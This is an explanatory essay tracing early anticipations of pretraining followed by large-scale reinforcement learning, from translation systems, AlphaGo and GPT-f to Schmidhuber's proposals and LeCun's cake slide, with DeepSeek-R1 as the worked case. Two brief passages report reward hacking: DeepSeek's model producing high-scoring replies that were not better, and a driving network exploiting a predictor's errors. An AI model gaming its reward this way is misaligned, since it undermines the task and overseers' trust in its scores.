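# Who foresaw pretraining followed by large-scale reinforcement learning?

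## What is the two-stage recipe, and what would count as having foreseen it?

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. It produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Since late 2024, the developers of the strongest models have trained them in two main stages. First, the network learns to predict text and other data. Then the same network attempts a great many tasks, and the developers adjust it to make its successful attempts more likely. Before 2022, several people wrote what look in hindsight like descriptions of this recipe. To judge how good those descriptions were, we need an account of what developers built and a standard for comparing the older texts with it.

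The first and broadest stage is pretraining. The network receives the start of a passage and gives a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights slightly to make the true next token more likely. After "The ice melted because the room was", a well-trained network puts a high probability on "warm" and almost none on "Tuesday". Researchers call this self-supervised learning because the text itself contains the answer, so nobody has to label anything. Over trillions of tokens the network learns grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning, since all of these help it predict. The result is a base model, which continues text and doesn't necessarily answer questions. If it receives "How do I get wine out of a carpet?", it may well continue with three more household questions, as a web page might.

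Supervised fine-tuning corrects this with examples. Someone writes a good reply to the carpet question ("Blot it, then apply cold water and a little detergent"), and developers train the network to predict that reply when given such a question. The mathematics is the same as in pretraining, but the data now consists of examples of the behaviour the developers want.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the network, called the policy, produces its own attempts instead of copying example replies. Something scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of asking for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A short program compares the model's final answer with 77 and returns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming task, the program runs the model's code against a set of tests.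 These are checkable rewards. No such program exists for a request like "explain opportunity cost", so developers ask people which of two replies they prefer and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences. RL against such a reward model is called RL from human feedback, or RLHF. Raschka's *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* explains that conventional language models went through pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and then usually RLHF, to steer them towards the style of answer people like and to make them safer.

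### DeepSeek-R1 as the worked case

OpenAI's o1 was the first public reasoning model, a language model trained with RL to write out its working at length before it answers. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 scored 74% on a hard school mathematics contest, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. By late 2026 the recipe is routine. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents the flagship model of that name as the product of bets on pretraining, RL and alignment, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) makes the whole training sequence public for a family of six open models.

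OpenAI published little about how it trained o1, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted at the time. The Chinese company DeepSeek published far more about its model R1 four months later, so R1 is the better case to study. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion adjustable numbers, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek had already trained this model to predict 14.8 trillion tokens. The researchers applied RL directly to it, without supervised fine-tuning, and called the result R1-Zero.

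The procedure is simple enough to follow by hand. A fixed prompt tells the model to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. For each question the model produces 16 attempts. Every attempt earns an accuracy reward, which depends on whether the answer is right or the code passes its tests, and a format reward for using the markers properly. The algorithm (Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO) then compares each attempt with its siblings:

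advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose that four of the 16 attempts are right and that only accuracy counts. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the right attempts and lowers it for those in the wrong ones. It limits sudden changes in the model by capping how much one update can gain from changing a probability and by penalizing drift from a reference copy, which DeepSeek refreshed every 400 steps. If all 16 attempts fail, their accuracy rewards are identical, so the model learns nothing from the question about getting answers right.

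DeepSeek ran this for 10,400 steps with 32 questions in each. It tested R1-Zero on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a number. R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% at the start to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the researchers took the most common answer from several attempts. The same base model with DeepSeek's ordinary fine-tuning scored 39.2%. R1-Zero's attempts also grew longer, although no one had asked for longer ones. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent over the run. "Wait" hardly appeared early on, then surged after about step 8,000.

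Some of the 2024 questions may have leaked into the pretraining data, which ran to July of that year. Guo and colleagues filtered the data for overlapping text but concede that the filter cannot catch paraphrases. The 2025 contest is better evidence because it took place after training, and the finished R1 solved 75% of it.

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, was hard to read, and was good mainly at problems with definite answers. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and alternated supervised fine-tuning with RL. The scores below show how each step affected performance in mathematics and on AlpacaEval, a test that compares a model's replies to general requests with another model's.

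| Model | Training step | Source of reward | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3-Base | Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | None | 15.6% | not reported |
| R1-Zero | RL directly on the base | Answer checks, format | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| R1, step 1 | Fine-tuning of the base on thousands of readable worked solutions | None | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| R1, step 2 | RL on reasoning problems | Answer checks, format, keeping to one language | 74.0% | 55.8% |
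| R1, step 3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | None | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1, final | RL on reasoning and general requests | Answer checks plus reward models | 79.8% | 87.6% |

Most of the examples in step 3 were correct solutions that DeepSeek selected from the step 2 model's output. Accounts differ on which network DeepSeek then trained on them. According to the training settings in the R1 paper, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model afresh. If so, the earlier RL affected the final R1 only through the examples. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), describes the fine-tuning as continuing from the RL-trained network. Either way, the last step applies RL to a pretrained network, and R1-Zero follows the recipe without this complication.

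The last step also shows why the source of reward matters. DeepSeek used the reward models for helpfulness and safety only in the final 400 of its 1,700 training steps, because longer exposure led to reward hacking, in which the model found replies that scored highly without being better. In one run, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. Reward hacking is much harder when the reward comes from a program that checks whether an answer equals 77.

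### Two rival expectations

In the 2010s there were two other serious ideas about how learning might produce general AI, and a text counts as foreseeing the two-stage recipe only if it departs from both. The first was RL from scratch, in which a network starts with random weights and learns everything from reward, in a game or a simulated world. The example to follow was AlphaGo Zero, which mastered Go without seeing a human game. (Guo and colleagues use "RL from scratch" to mean RL on a pretrained base without fine-tuning, but here it always means starting from random weights.) The second was prediction alone. A large enough predictor, trained on enough data, would be able to do whatever its data describe, and the user would need only the right prompt.

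DeepSeek's experiments are only indirect evidence about RL from scratch, because none of them started from a random network. They did include weaker bases. With two small models, of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers), RL brought no meaningful gain on AIME, and the answers grew longer and began to repeat themselves. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen base reached 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps. The arithmetic of the advantage suggests that RL needs a base that sometimes succeeds, since the accuracy reward has nothing to reinforce if a network never produces a right answer. A random network would practically never solve a contest problem. What the base had learned also mattered, not only its size. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics rose to 22.3% with RL, while the version of it that had ordinary instruction training scored 7.9%.

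The case for prediction alone is stronger than the jump from 15.6% to 77.9% might suggest. Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models hold substantial potential for complex reasoning, and they note that their base model's training data included a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Lambert likewise describes RL as taking behaviour that occasionally works in the base model and making it reliable. Someone who expected prediction alone to be enough could fairly claim that most of the ability was already there, but they would not have told anyone to build the RL stage that made it usable. That stage had become standard by December 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called RL on checkable rewards the "de facto new major stage" of training (quoted in Willison 2025).

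### Seven tests for a forecast

"First learn to predict, then learn from reward" is vague enough that a generous reader can find it in many old texts. The seven tests below are meant to limit such readings. They were devised for this comparison, with knowledge of how things turned out, and none of the forecasters agreed to be judged by them.

1. Prediction comes first. The network learns to predict a large body of data before reward plays any part.
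2. RL then acts on the same network. A design in which a predictor merely advises a separate decision-making program does not pass.
3. The tasks are broad and include language or work on a computer. Board games and simulated robots are not enough.
4. The author names the source of reward, such as human ratings, a reward model or a software test.
5. The model writes out its working before it answers.
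6. The RL stage is large.
7. The author gives a date or a degree of confidence.

An accurate description of DeepSeek-R1 written in 2020 would pass the first six tests. A description of RL from scratch would fail the first test, and a description of prediction alone would fail the second.

A text passes test 6, which requires the RL to be "large", if its author expects RL either to consume a large part of the computing or to supply a large part of the ability. A text that predicts only a light adjustment of tone at the end does not pass. Either condition is enough because RL can add a lot of ability for a small share of the spending. DeepSeek put the cost of turning its base model into R1, R1-Zero included, at $294,000, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gives that figure alongside roughly $6 million for the base model. Everything after pretraining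 was therefore about a twentieth of the total cost, though RL's share has grown since, and RL multiplied the AIME score by five.

The tests are not equally important, so adding up passes would mislead. A text must pass tests 1 and 2 to count at all, because one that fails either is about a different recipe, even if it is right about the rest. Tests 3 to 6 measure how much of the actual recipe the author had in mind. A text can also be specific without being correct. If it names a source of reward that developers hardly used, it passes test 4 but is still wrong on that point, and it deserves more credit than a text too vague to be wrong. Test 7 exists for much the same reason, since a forecast with neither a date nor a probability is very hard to prove wrong. Only what an author wrote at the time counts, not later recollections of what they had in mind.

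### Building, proposing and forecasting

People can be early in three ways. An engineer can build a system that predicts first and learns from reward afterwards, perhaps because it saves data on one narrow problem, and have no opinion about general AI. A researcher can propose the combination and argue that others should try it, without expecting them to or thinking it would lead very far. And someone who has never trained a network can forecast that developers will adopt the recipe and that it will lead to general AI. The engineer's working system shows that the idea was available and sound, while the forecaster risks being wrong about the future of a whole field. Test 7 applies only to forecasters, because a working system shouldn't be marked down for lacking a date.

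The distinction matters most where one person did two of these things in different years, or where a proposal has since come to be regarded as a forecast. A sentence beginning "a promising direction would be" is a proposal. A forecast has to state what will happen, or at least how likely it is.

The cut-off is the end of 2021. Early in 2022 OpenAI published InstructGPT, a language model trained with RLHF, and Raschka notes that the InstructGPT paper described the recipe behind the first ChatGPT. Lambert places some of the earliest efforts to train language models on problems with checkable answers in 2022 and 2023. From then on, an observer could work out much of the recipe by extrapolating a little from the news, which was easier than foreseeing it in 2016 or 2020. However, a few authors who had been developing a view for years set it down fully only in 2022. Texts from that year therefore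 count if they appeared before ChatGPT's release on 30 November and complete a line of thought that their author had begun earlier. They are labelled as later than the cut-off wherever they come up, and they earn less credit for any detail that InstructGPT had already made public.

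## Who built or proposed the recipe first?

Engineers were training single networks on both prediction and reward almost a decade before DeepSeek-R1. Most did so because, on their particular problem, imitation trained the network for something slightly different from what they wanted, and RL from scratch either failed or looked like a slow way to start.

### Headlines and translations

By 2015 researchers usually built a summariser or translator by training a network to predict the next word of a human-written answer. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, pointed out two faults with this method. During training the network always received the correct preceding words, but in use it had to continue from words it had generated itself, so one bad choice could lead to another. The training objective also scored each word separately,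 while researchers judged the finished text by its overlap with a human reference, using measures such as BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries.

RL deals with both faults, because the network writes a whole sentence and receives the sentence's score as its reward. But RL needs a partly trained network to start from. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10^40 possible ten-word sentences, and a random network will practically never write a good one. Ranzato and colleagues estimated that a network well trained to predict the next word in effect chooses among about 50 words at each step, which leaves about 10^17 sentences. Their method therefore began with ordinary next-word training. It then applied RL to the last two or three words of each sentence and extended it toward the beginning, a few words at a time, until it covered the whole sentence.

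The summary score rose from 13.01 to 16.22, translation from 17.74 to 20.73 and image captions from 27.8 to 29.16. RL from a random start never converged in a reasonable time. Not all of the improvement came from the reward, though. A rival method that trained the network on its own words, without any reward, reached 20.12 in translation, about four fifths of the improvement. On summaries the same method did slightly worse than plain next-word training, so the reward seems to have mattered there. The reward's effect was also narrow, as summarisers trained on ROUGE scored 5.80 on BLEU, below the 8.16 of the network without RL.

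Ranzato and colleagues credit earlier teams in computer vision and speech recognition with training networks by prediction and then applying the same RL algorithm. Ranzato's team added the gradual schedule.

Google tried the idea on a much larger translator a year later. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) trained a network on 36 million pairs of English and French sentences for about six days on 96 graphics processors (GPUs), then trained it with RL for about three more days. The reward was again an overlap score. To decide which translations to reinforce, the algorithm subtracted the average reward, estimated from 15 sampled translations, from each translation's reward. DeepSeek later used the same calculation in GRPO with 16 attempts, except that GRPO also divides by the standard deviation.

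RL raised the BLEU score for French from 38.95 to 39.92 but slightly lowered the score for German, from 24.67 to 24.60. Google then asked people to rate French translations produced by combinations of eight networks on a scale from 0 to 6. RL had raised the combinations' BLEU score from 40.35 to 41.16, but their average rating went from 4.46 to 4.44, which is no real difference in a comparison of 500 sentences. Wu and colleagues offered several explanations, including the small sample and a mismatch between BLEU and real quality, and they left RL out of their experiments on Google's production data. Anyone who read the paper in 2016 could reasonably have concluded that RL on text took a lot of computation to raise a score without improving the translations.

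### Go, with human games and without

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, built by the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, which was the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go. Its training began with a network learning to predict the human's next move in 28.4 million positions from games between strong amateurs. This is the same task as next-word prediction, with a board position in place of the preceding text. The network predicted the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system.

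DeepMind then copied the imitation network's weights into a second network and had it play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Every move earned +1 if the network won the game and −1 if it lost. The second network beat the imitation network in more than 80% of their games, a gain of roughly one amateur rank on the paper's rating scale. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong open-source program that simulates 100,000 continuations per move. The best previous network trained only on human moves had won 11%. Imitation took about three weeks on 50 GPUs, while self-play took one day, about a twentieth of the time. The share of spending that DeepSeek devoted to RL nine years later happens to be similar.

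The complete AlphaGo program also searched ahead through possible continuations, and the imitation network worked better in that search than the stronger RL network. Silver and colleagues guessed that this was because people consider a variety of promising moves, whereas RL concentrates on the single best one. So when AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, its move suggestions came from the imitation network, which had no RL training. The RL network contributed indirectly, by playing some 30 million games on which a separate network was trained to estimate who was winning.

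In 2017 DeepMind dropped the human games and trained AlphaGo Zero from random play, giving it only the rules. At each position the program searched ahead, and its network learned to predict both the move the search chose and the eventual winner. A better network made the next search stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from. AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the earlier version of AlphaGo that had beaten a champion. Within months, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi under the name AlphaZero, again with no knowledge beyond the rules.

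DeepMind had built the two-stage version first, then removed the first stage and obtained a much better player. The 100–0 score doesn't isolate the effect of human games, because the training method also changed. AlphaGo's self-play stage had trained the network without any search, while AlphaGo Zero used search inside the training loop, and some of the improvement may have come from that. Still, the result made human data seem like a temporary aid that a sufficiently good RL method would make unnecessary.

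Go also has properties that hardly any useful work shares. Its rules are complete, so a computer can simulate the consequences of a move exactly and with little computation. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) reports that AlphaZero needed about 20 million games of chess to become superhuman and played them in about four hours, or some 1,400 games a second. No one can produce and grade legal briefs at that rate. A finished game also has an undisputed winner, so a Go program can raise its win rate only by playing better, whereas Google's translation systems could raise their BLEU score without pleasing readers.

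Self-play has another important advantage for RL from scratch. Even when both players are bad, one of them wins, so a randomly initialized network earns a mix of rewards from its first games, and training has something to reinforce. The same network would get zero reward on every attempt at a contest mathematics problem.

What AlphaZero learned in one game also did not carry over to others. The method was general, but *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess could not play Go well. Pretraining on text, by contrast, gives a model a single body of knowledge that helps with many tasks.

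### Back to human data

DeepMind returned to imitation in 2019 with AlphaStar, which played the game StarCraft II. A StarCraft player commands many units at once, sees only part of the map and may not learn until much later whether an early decision was sound, so random play teaches very little. AlphaStar first imitated human replays, which made it better than about 84% of active players. RL against a league of other AlphaStar agents then raised that to more than 99.8%. During RL, DeepMind also penalised the agent for drifting too far from the human-like policy it had started with, much as DeepSeek later penalised drift from a reference copy of its model.

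The early system that most resembled R1 appeared a year later and attracted much less attention. Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, introduced GPT-f, an OpenAI language model that wrote proofs in Metamath, a formal language in which a short program can check every step. GPT-f could invent useful intermediate expressions, which older provers did badly. To prove that 3 + 2 = 5, for example, the model may propose going through 4 + 1, which appears nowhere in the goal. The checker confirms that the step is legal and returns two smaller goals, 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5. The second follows directly from the definition of 5, and the search continues with the first.

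Polu and Sutskever pretrained the strongest versions of GPT-f on 260 billion tokens of web text, then on 16 billion tokens of code and mathematics. Next they trained the model on the human-written proofs in a library of about 38,000 theorems. The model then attempted theorems from its own training set. Polu and Sutskever added the proofs that passed the checker to the training data, retrained the model and repeated the process. They also trained the same network, using both successful and failed attempts, to predict whether a given goal would be provable, and used those predictions to guide the proof search.

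| Training of the 700-million-parameter GPT-f | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Proofs only, from random weights | 31.58% |
| Web text, then proofs | 39.61% |
| Web text, code and mathematics, then proofs | 42.56% |
| The same, after two rounds on its own checked proofs | 43.15% |
| The same two rounds, with the prediction of success | 47.21% |

With a longer search the final model proved 56.22% of the theorems in a held-out set. The previous best system had proved 21.16%.

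This technique, called expert iteration, counts as RL here because the model tried things, a checker rewarded some of them, and training made those more likely, although the weights changed only through ordinary predictive training on selected attempts. It is a weaker example of large-scale RL, because pretraining added 11 percentage points, while retraining on checked proofs added less than one by itself and under five with the prediction of success. Polu and Sutskever thought that more rounds would probably help, but each one used about 20,000 GPU-hours. Polu and other colleagues later took expert iteration further, and *FIMO* (2023) credits that work with raising the success rate again.

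Polu and Sutskever compared theorem proving to Go because a computer can recognise success and generate new practice material in both. They hoped that AlphaZero's success would carry over to theorem proving. Sutskever had co-authored the AlphaGo paper.

### Schmidhuber's controller and predictor

While these teams were building their systems, Jürgen Schmidhuber, then at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, proposed something more ambitious. *On Learning to Think* (Schmidhuber, 2015) describes an agent made of two networks. The larger one, the world model M, learns to predict everything the agent will observe, including its rewards. The smaller one, the controller C, learns by RL how to act. Training alternates between them. C attempts tasks and learns from reward while M's weights stay frozen, then M trains again on the now longer record of the agent's experience.

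Earlier designs, including Schmidhuber's own from 1990, used the model M as a simulator and worked through possible futures one moment at a time. The new design lets the controller C find its own uses for M. C can send signals into M and read the response, both before and while it acts, and reward determines which exchanges it learns to make. Schmidhuber hoped that C would learn to plan in large steps and to reason by analogy. In his example, a robot has to put toys into boxes. If M has already learned from videos of people doing this, it should contain detectors for typical hand and elbow movements, and C has much less to learn if it can find them.

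He gave a theoretical reason why prediction should help with later tasks. Let p be the knowledge in M and q a program that solves the new task. K(q | p) is the length of the shortest program that computes q when p is available. If K(q | p) is small, searching for that short program will take much less time than searching for q from scratch. The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish for which tasks K(q | p) will be small, and the whole approach depends on that empirical question. The report contains no experiments, which he left to later papers.

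*One Big Net For Everything* (Schmidhuber, 2018) merged the two networks into one, called ONE. To learn a new skill, a copy of ONE practises by trial and error, using either RL or an evolutionary search over weights. ONE then trains on recordings of the copy's successful behaviour, and on recordings of older skills so that it doesn't forget them. At the same time, it learns to predict all recorded observations, including those from failed trials. A user could set the task with a spoken command. Schmidhuber noted that trial and error is usually much harder than learning from examples by gradient descent, and he designed the system to do most of its learning the second way.

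### Did DeepSeek follow him?

In early 2025, soon after R1 came out, Schmidhuber posted that DeepSeek "uses elements of" his 2015 system and its 2018 refinement (text preserved in Pluimers, *Jürgen Schmidhuber on X*, 2025). He described the 2015 controller as an RL "prompt engineer" and the merged 2018 version as a distilled chain-of-thought system. He traces distillation, which means training one network on another's behaviour, to his 1991 work. Others have repeated the claim in stronger terms. Boston Global Forum's *Learning to Think* (2025) credits the 2015 proposal with anticipating today's reasoning architectures, and akmaier, in *Five Months in Munich*, connects R1's distillation to the 1991 method.

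Parts of this are right. The 2015 controller anticipated reasoning models, since it spends time on internal steps before it acts and learns from reward which steps are worth taking. The 2018 paper also closely matches one stage of R1, the fine-tuning on solutions from an RL-trained network. If DeepSeek went back to the base model for this stage, it trained one network on the recorded successes of another, just as ONE trains on recordings of its copy.

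The differences are larger, though. "Prompt engineer" is a label from the 2020s. In the 2015 design, C and M exchange streams of numbers, which need not be words a person could read. M is frozen during RL, so reward never changes the network that holds the knowledge, whereas DeepSeek applied RL to the pretrained model itself. This difference remains even if C and M, once connected, are seen as a single network in which only a few connections learn.

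A second difference is where the knowledge comes from. M and ONE learn mainly from the agent's own history of observations and actions. R1's base model learned from text, largely written by people, before it attempted any tasks. The toy-box example shows that Schmidhuber saw the value of watching people, but neither paper makes a vast human corpus the foundation of the system. In the 2018 paper, Schmidhuber wrote that learning to control might benefit from good predictions but did not essentially depend on them. DeepSeek's failure to make progress with RL on two small base models suggests that a good predictor is essential.

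The claim about distillation also leaves out R1's main result, which is that R1-Zero improved through RL alone, with no stage that trained one network on another's recorded successes.

Resemblance doesn't establish influence, and the documented sources of the working systems are other work. *Nature* received the AlphaGo paper on 11 November 2015, nineteen days before the date on *On Learning to Think*. Schmidhuber traces the ideas in his report to a 2014 grant proposal, but that doesn't show that DeepMind knew of them. The GPT-f paper cited AlphaZero and expert iteration as its models. DeepSeek could have arrived at R1 from pretrained language models, standard RL algorithms and checkable answers without either of Schmidhuber's papers. He deserves credit for an early and unusually general proposal, but the evidence doesn't show that the developers of these systems used it.

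### How the early work fares on the seven tests

None of these works is a forecast, so the seventh test doesn't apply. The other six give a mixed picture.

| Work | 1. Prediction first | 2. RL on the same network | 3. Broad tasks | 4. Source of reward | 5. Written working | 6. Large RL stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranzato and colleagues | On narrow data | Yes | No | Overlap with a reference text | No | Partly |
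| Wu and colleagues | On narrow data | Yes | No | Overlap with a reference text | No | In time, not in benefit |
| AlphaGo (Silver and colleagues) | On narrow data | Yes | No | Winning | No | In benefit, not in time |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | No pretrained network | No | Winning | No | Yes |
| AlphaStar | On narrow data | Yes | No | Winning | No | Yes |
| GPT-f (Polu and Sutskever) | Yes | Yes | No | Proof checker | Formal steps only | No |
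| *On Learning to Think* (Schmidhuber) | In alternation | No | In principle | In general terms | Hidden, not written | Yes |
| *One Big Net For Everything* (Schmidhuber) | In alternation | Through a copy | In principle | In general terms | No | Partly |

The "narrow data" reservation is serious because AlphaGo, AlphaStar and the translation systems first learned from examples of the same task for which they later received reward. In R1's terms, that is closer to supervised fine-tuning than to pretraining, and a strict reading of the first test would exclude all of them. GPT-f is the only entry that clearly passes both essential tests, and it had a checkable reward five years before R1. But it only proved theorems in one formal language, and most of its improvement came from pretraining.

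Schmidhuber was the only one of these authors to present his design as a route to a general problem solver, and he gave no date or probability for it. Among those who built a system, Polu and Sutskever came closest to that claim. They argued that proving theorems very likely requires general and flexible reasoning, so progress there would be progress in reasoning more broadly. They also saw a strategy for continuous self-improvement in their results, which was to keep training the prover on its own proofs. They did not say that a language model trained this way would become good at anything else.

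## What did Yann LeCun's cake predict?

The early text that people most often read as a description of the two-stage recipe is a slide of a cake that Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, showed at the NIPS machine-learning conference in December 2016. He told the audience that if intelligence is a cake, "the bulk of the cake is unsupervised learning", supervised learning is the icing, and RL is the cherry. He used "unsupervised learning" to mean what researchers now call self-supervised learning.

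Many RL researchers disliked the image, according to Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019). DeepMind replied with a picture of a cake covered in cherries, which Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley showed in his own NIPS talk a year later. The joke's serious point was that rewards need not be rare. Abbeel's example was a method that treats whatever the machine achieved as if it had been the goal, so a robot that pushes a puck to the wrong spot still learns how to push a puck to that spot.

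### The argument from bits

LeCun chose the layers by how much information each kind of learning supplies. He gave figures for them in *A Path to AI*, a set of slides that went online in January 2017.

| Layer | Kind of learning | What the machine predicts | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry | "Pure" RL | An occasional reward, which is a single number | A few bits for some samples |
| Icing | Supervised | A category or a few numbers | 10 to 10,000 bits per sample |
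| Sponge | Unsupervised, or predictive | Any part of the input, such as future video frames | Millions of bits per sample |

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A label that picks one category out of 1,000 supplies about ten bits, because ten such questions can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. A win or a loss supplies at most one bit.

The reasoning came from Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, whom LeCun quoted on the slides. The brain has about 10^14 connections, and a person lives for about 10^9 seconds. Setting all those connections from experience would take about 10^5 constraints per second, and only the senses deliver that much, because rewards and lessons arrive far too slowly. LeCun told an audience in 2020 that Hinton had made this argument for decades and that he himself had been "skeptical for a long time", according to Synced (2020).

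DeepSeek's figures show how wide the gap is for a language model. With a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, picking out the right one takes at most 17 bits, since 2^17 is 131,072. Compare the pretraining of DeepSeek's base model with a million RL episodes that a program scores as right or wrong:

pretraining: 14.8 trillion tokens × 17 bits ≈ 250 trillion bits

RL: 1 million episodes × 1 bit = 1 million bits

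Pretraining comes out ahead by a factor of 250 million. Both figures are upper limits, though, because an outcome that the network already expected tells it little. A token to which the network gave probability p supplies −log₂ p bits, so one that it thought had a one-in-four chance supplies two. For a reward, if a fraction p of attempts succeed, the average information per attempt is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

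The outcome of an attempt provides 0.81 bits of information when a quarter of attempts succeed, 0.011 bits when one in a thousand does, and zero when none do. If tokens average two bits and a quarter of attempts succeed, pretraining still provides about 36 million times as much information as the million episodes.

LeCun's figure of "millions" of bits per sample was for video. By the same arithmetic, a 4,000-token passage of text contains at most 68,000 bits, so text supplies an enormous total only because there is so much of it.

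### Unreliable bits

LeCun added a warning beside the figure for predictive learning: "But these are unreliable bits!" He was probably thinking of video, where most of the detail in the next frame, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree, is unpredictable and unimportant. Text has the same problem on a smaller scale. Learning whether a writer chose "sofa" or "couch" is almost useless, yet it may yield a full bit, which is also the most that learning whether a proof is correct can yield.

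R1-Zero is a good test of how much this matters. Its RL run comprised 5.3 million attempts (10,400 × 32 × 16). If each accuracy reward was either right or wrong, the rewards contained at most 5.3 million bits, or two thirds of a megabyte, which is less than many phone photographs. Yet training on them multiplied the model's AIME score by five.

So little information could have such a large effect because the network already had most of what it needed. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one candidate in a million, if the right one is among them. Each reward also applied to a whole solution, and training made every token in a successful solution more likely. But 5.3 million bits for 671 billion parameters is only one bit per 126,000 parameters. Rewards on that scale could select among abilities the network already had but could not have built the network.

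The argument from bits therefore explains very well why RL on language tasks should start from a pretrained model, but it is a poor way to predict how much RL will then add. LeCun compared only how much information each kind of learning provides, and RL that provides very little information can still use a lot of computing or greatly improve a model's ability.

### From proportions to order

In February 2019 LeCun changed the label on the sponge from "unsupervised" to "self-supervised" learning. He and his colleague Ishan Misra later explained in Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021) that "unsupervised" suggests learning without feedback, when the method uses far more feedback than supervised learning or RL. Only the name changed. LeCun's slides for an October 2019 talk, *Energy-Based Approaches To Representation Learning*, kept the three layers and the same numbers of bits.

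LeCun's slide compares amounts, under a heading about how much information the machine needs to predict. The cake image also suggests an order of training, since a cake is baked before it is decorated. But a system that learned from prediction and reward side by side throughout training, as Schmidhuber's alternating controller and predictor would, could have the same proportions.

LeCun stated the order of training later, separately from the cake. In a February 2020 keynote, he described self-supervised learning as "learning to represent the world before learning a task", according to TechTalks' *Self-supervised learning* (2020). He said that learning a task would then take few trials and few samples. In March 2021, he and Misra described how language models of the time went through a self-supervised phase and then supervised fine-tuning for a particular job, such as sorting texts by topic.

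LeCun's most specific statement is in *Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, 2021), his slides for a Harvard seminar on 18 May 2021: "SSL pre-training precedes a supervised or RL phase", where SSL means self-supervised learning. The line is absent from the October 2019 slides, though he may have used it in other talks before the Harvard one. His evidence for this order was strong but came from supervised learning. One speech system in the talk trained on 960 hours of unlabelled recordings, then needed only ten minutes of labelled speech to match the previous best result, which had used 100 hours of labelled speech.

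That sentence passes the first of the seven tests and probably the second, though LeCun may have expected RL to change only a small part added on top of the pretrained network, rather than the network itself. One of the image systems in the same talk used its labels that way. The sentence doesn't specify tasks, a source of reward, written working or a date. LeCun also seems to have expected a small RL stage, which was wrong, since the whole appeal of pretraining for him was that RL would then need "few trials". By May 2021, putting pretraining before RL was no longer much of a prediction, because Polu and Sutskever had done it with GPT-f the year before.

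### A cake made of video

On the same Harvard slide, LeCun listed a second use for self-supervised learning, building predictive models for planning and control. This had been his main interest from the start. *Predictive Learning*, the abstract of his 2016 talk, includes text among the raw data from which machines should learn, but mainly argues that machines need predictive models of the world for planning and for model-based RL, in which an agent tries out actions in a learned simulator before trying them in reality. His January 2017 slides show such an agent, with separate modules for perceiving, simulating the world, choosing actions and estimating their cost. The predictor in this design provides information to the module that chooses actions but never becomes that module, so it fails the second test.

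An experiment in the October 2019 slides shows how the parts fit together. LeCun and his colleagues tracked cars on a motorway with an overhead camera and trained a network on the recordings to predict how the surrounding traffic would move relative to a given car. They then trained a second network to drive, entirely within those predictions. They ran the first network forward 20 steps at a time, calculated a penalty that rose when the car left its lane or came too close to another, and adjusted the driving network to lower it. The method worked only after they also penalized uncertain predictions. Otherwise, the driving network could steer into unfamiliar situations where the first network's predictions wrongly gave a low penalty, a failure much like reward hacking.

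LeCun (2019) made forecasts, which the cake slide had not, in *Deep Learning Hardware*, a paper for a conference of chip designers. He predicted that self-supervised predictive models would be the central component of systems that use planning and model-based RL, for applications such as robotic grasping and self-driving cars. He also expected future systems to learn mostly by self-supervision and to be much larger than those of 2019, because the supply of raw video was practically unlimited. He thought most of their computation would still consist of convolutions, the main operation in his own image networks.

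LeCun was right about self-supervision and size. But the data that made the difference was text, and the networks were transformers, which he described in the same paper as increasingly popular for translation and language. In *World Models and Generative Adversarial Networks*, part of the notes for his 2020 course, he still called world models for control one of the most important uses of self-supervised learning.

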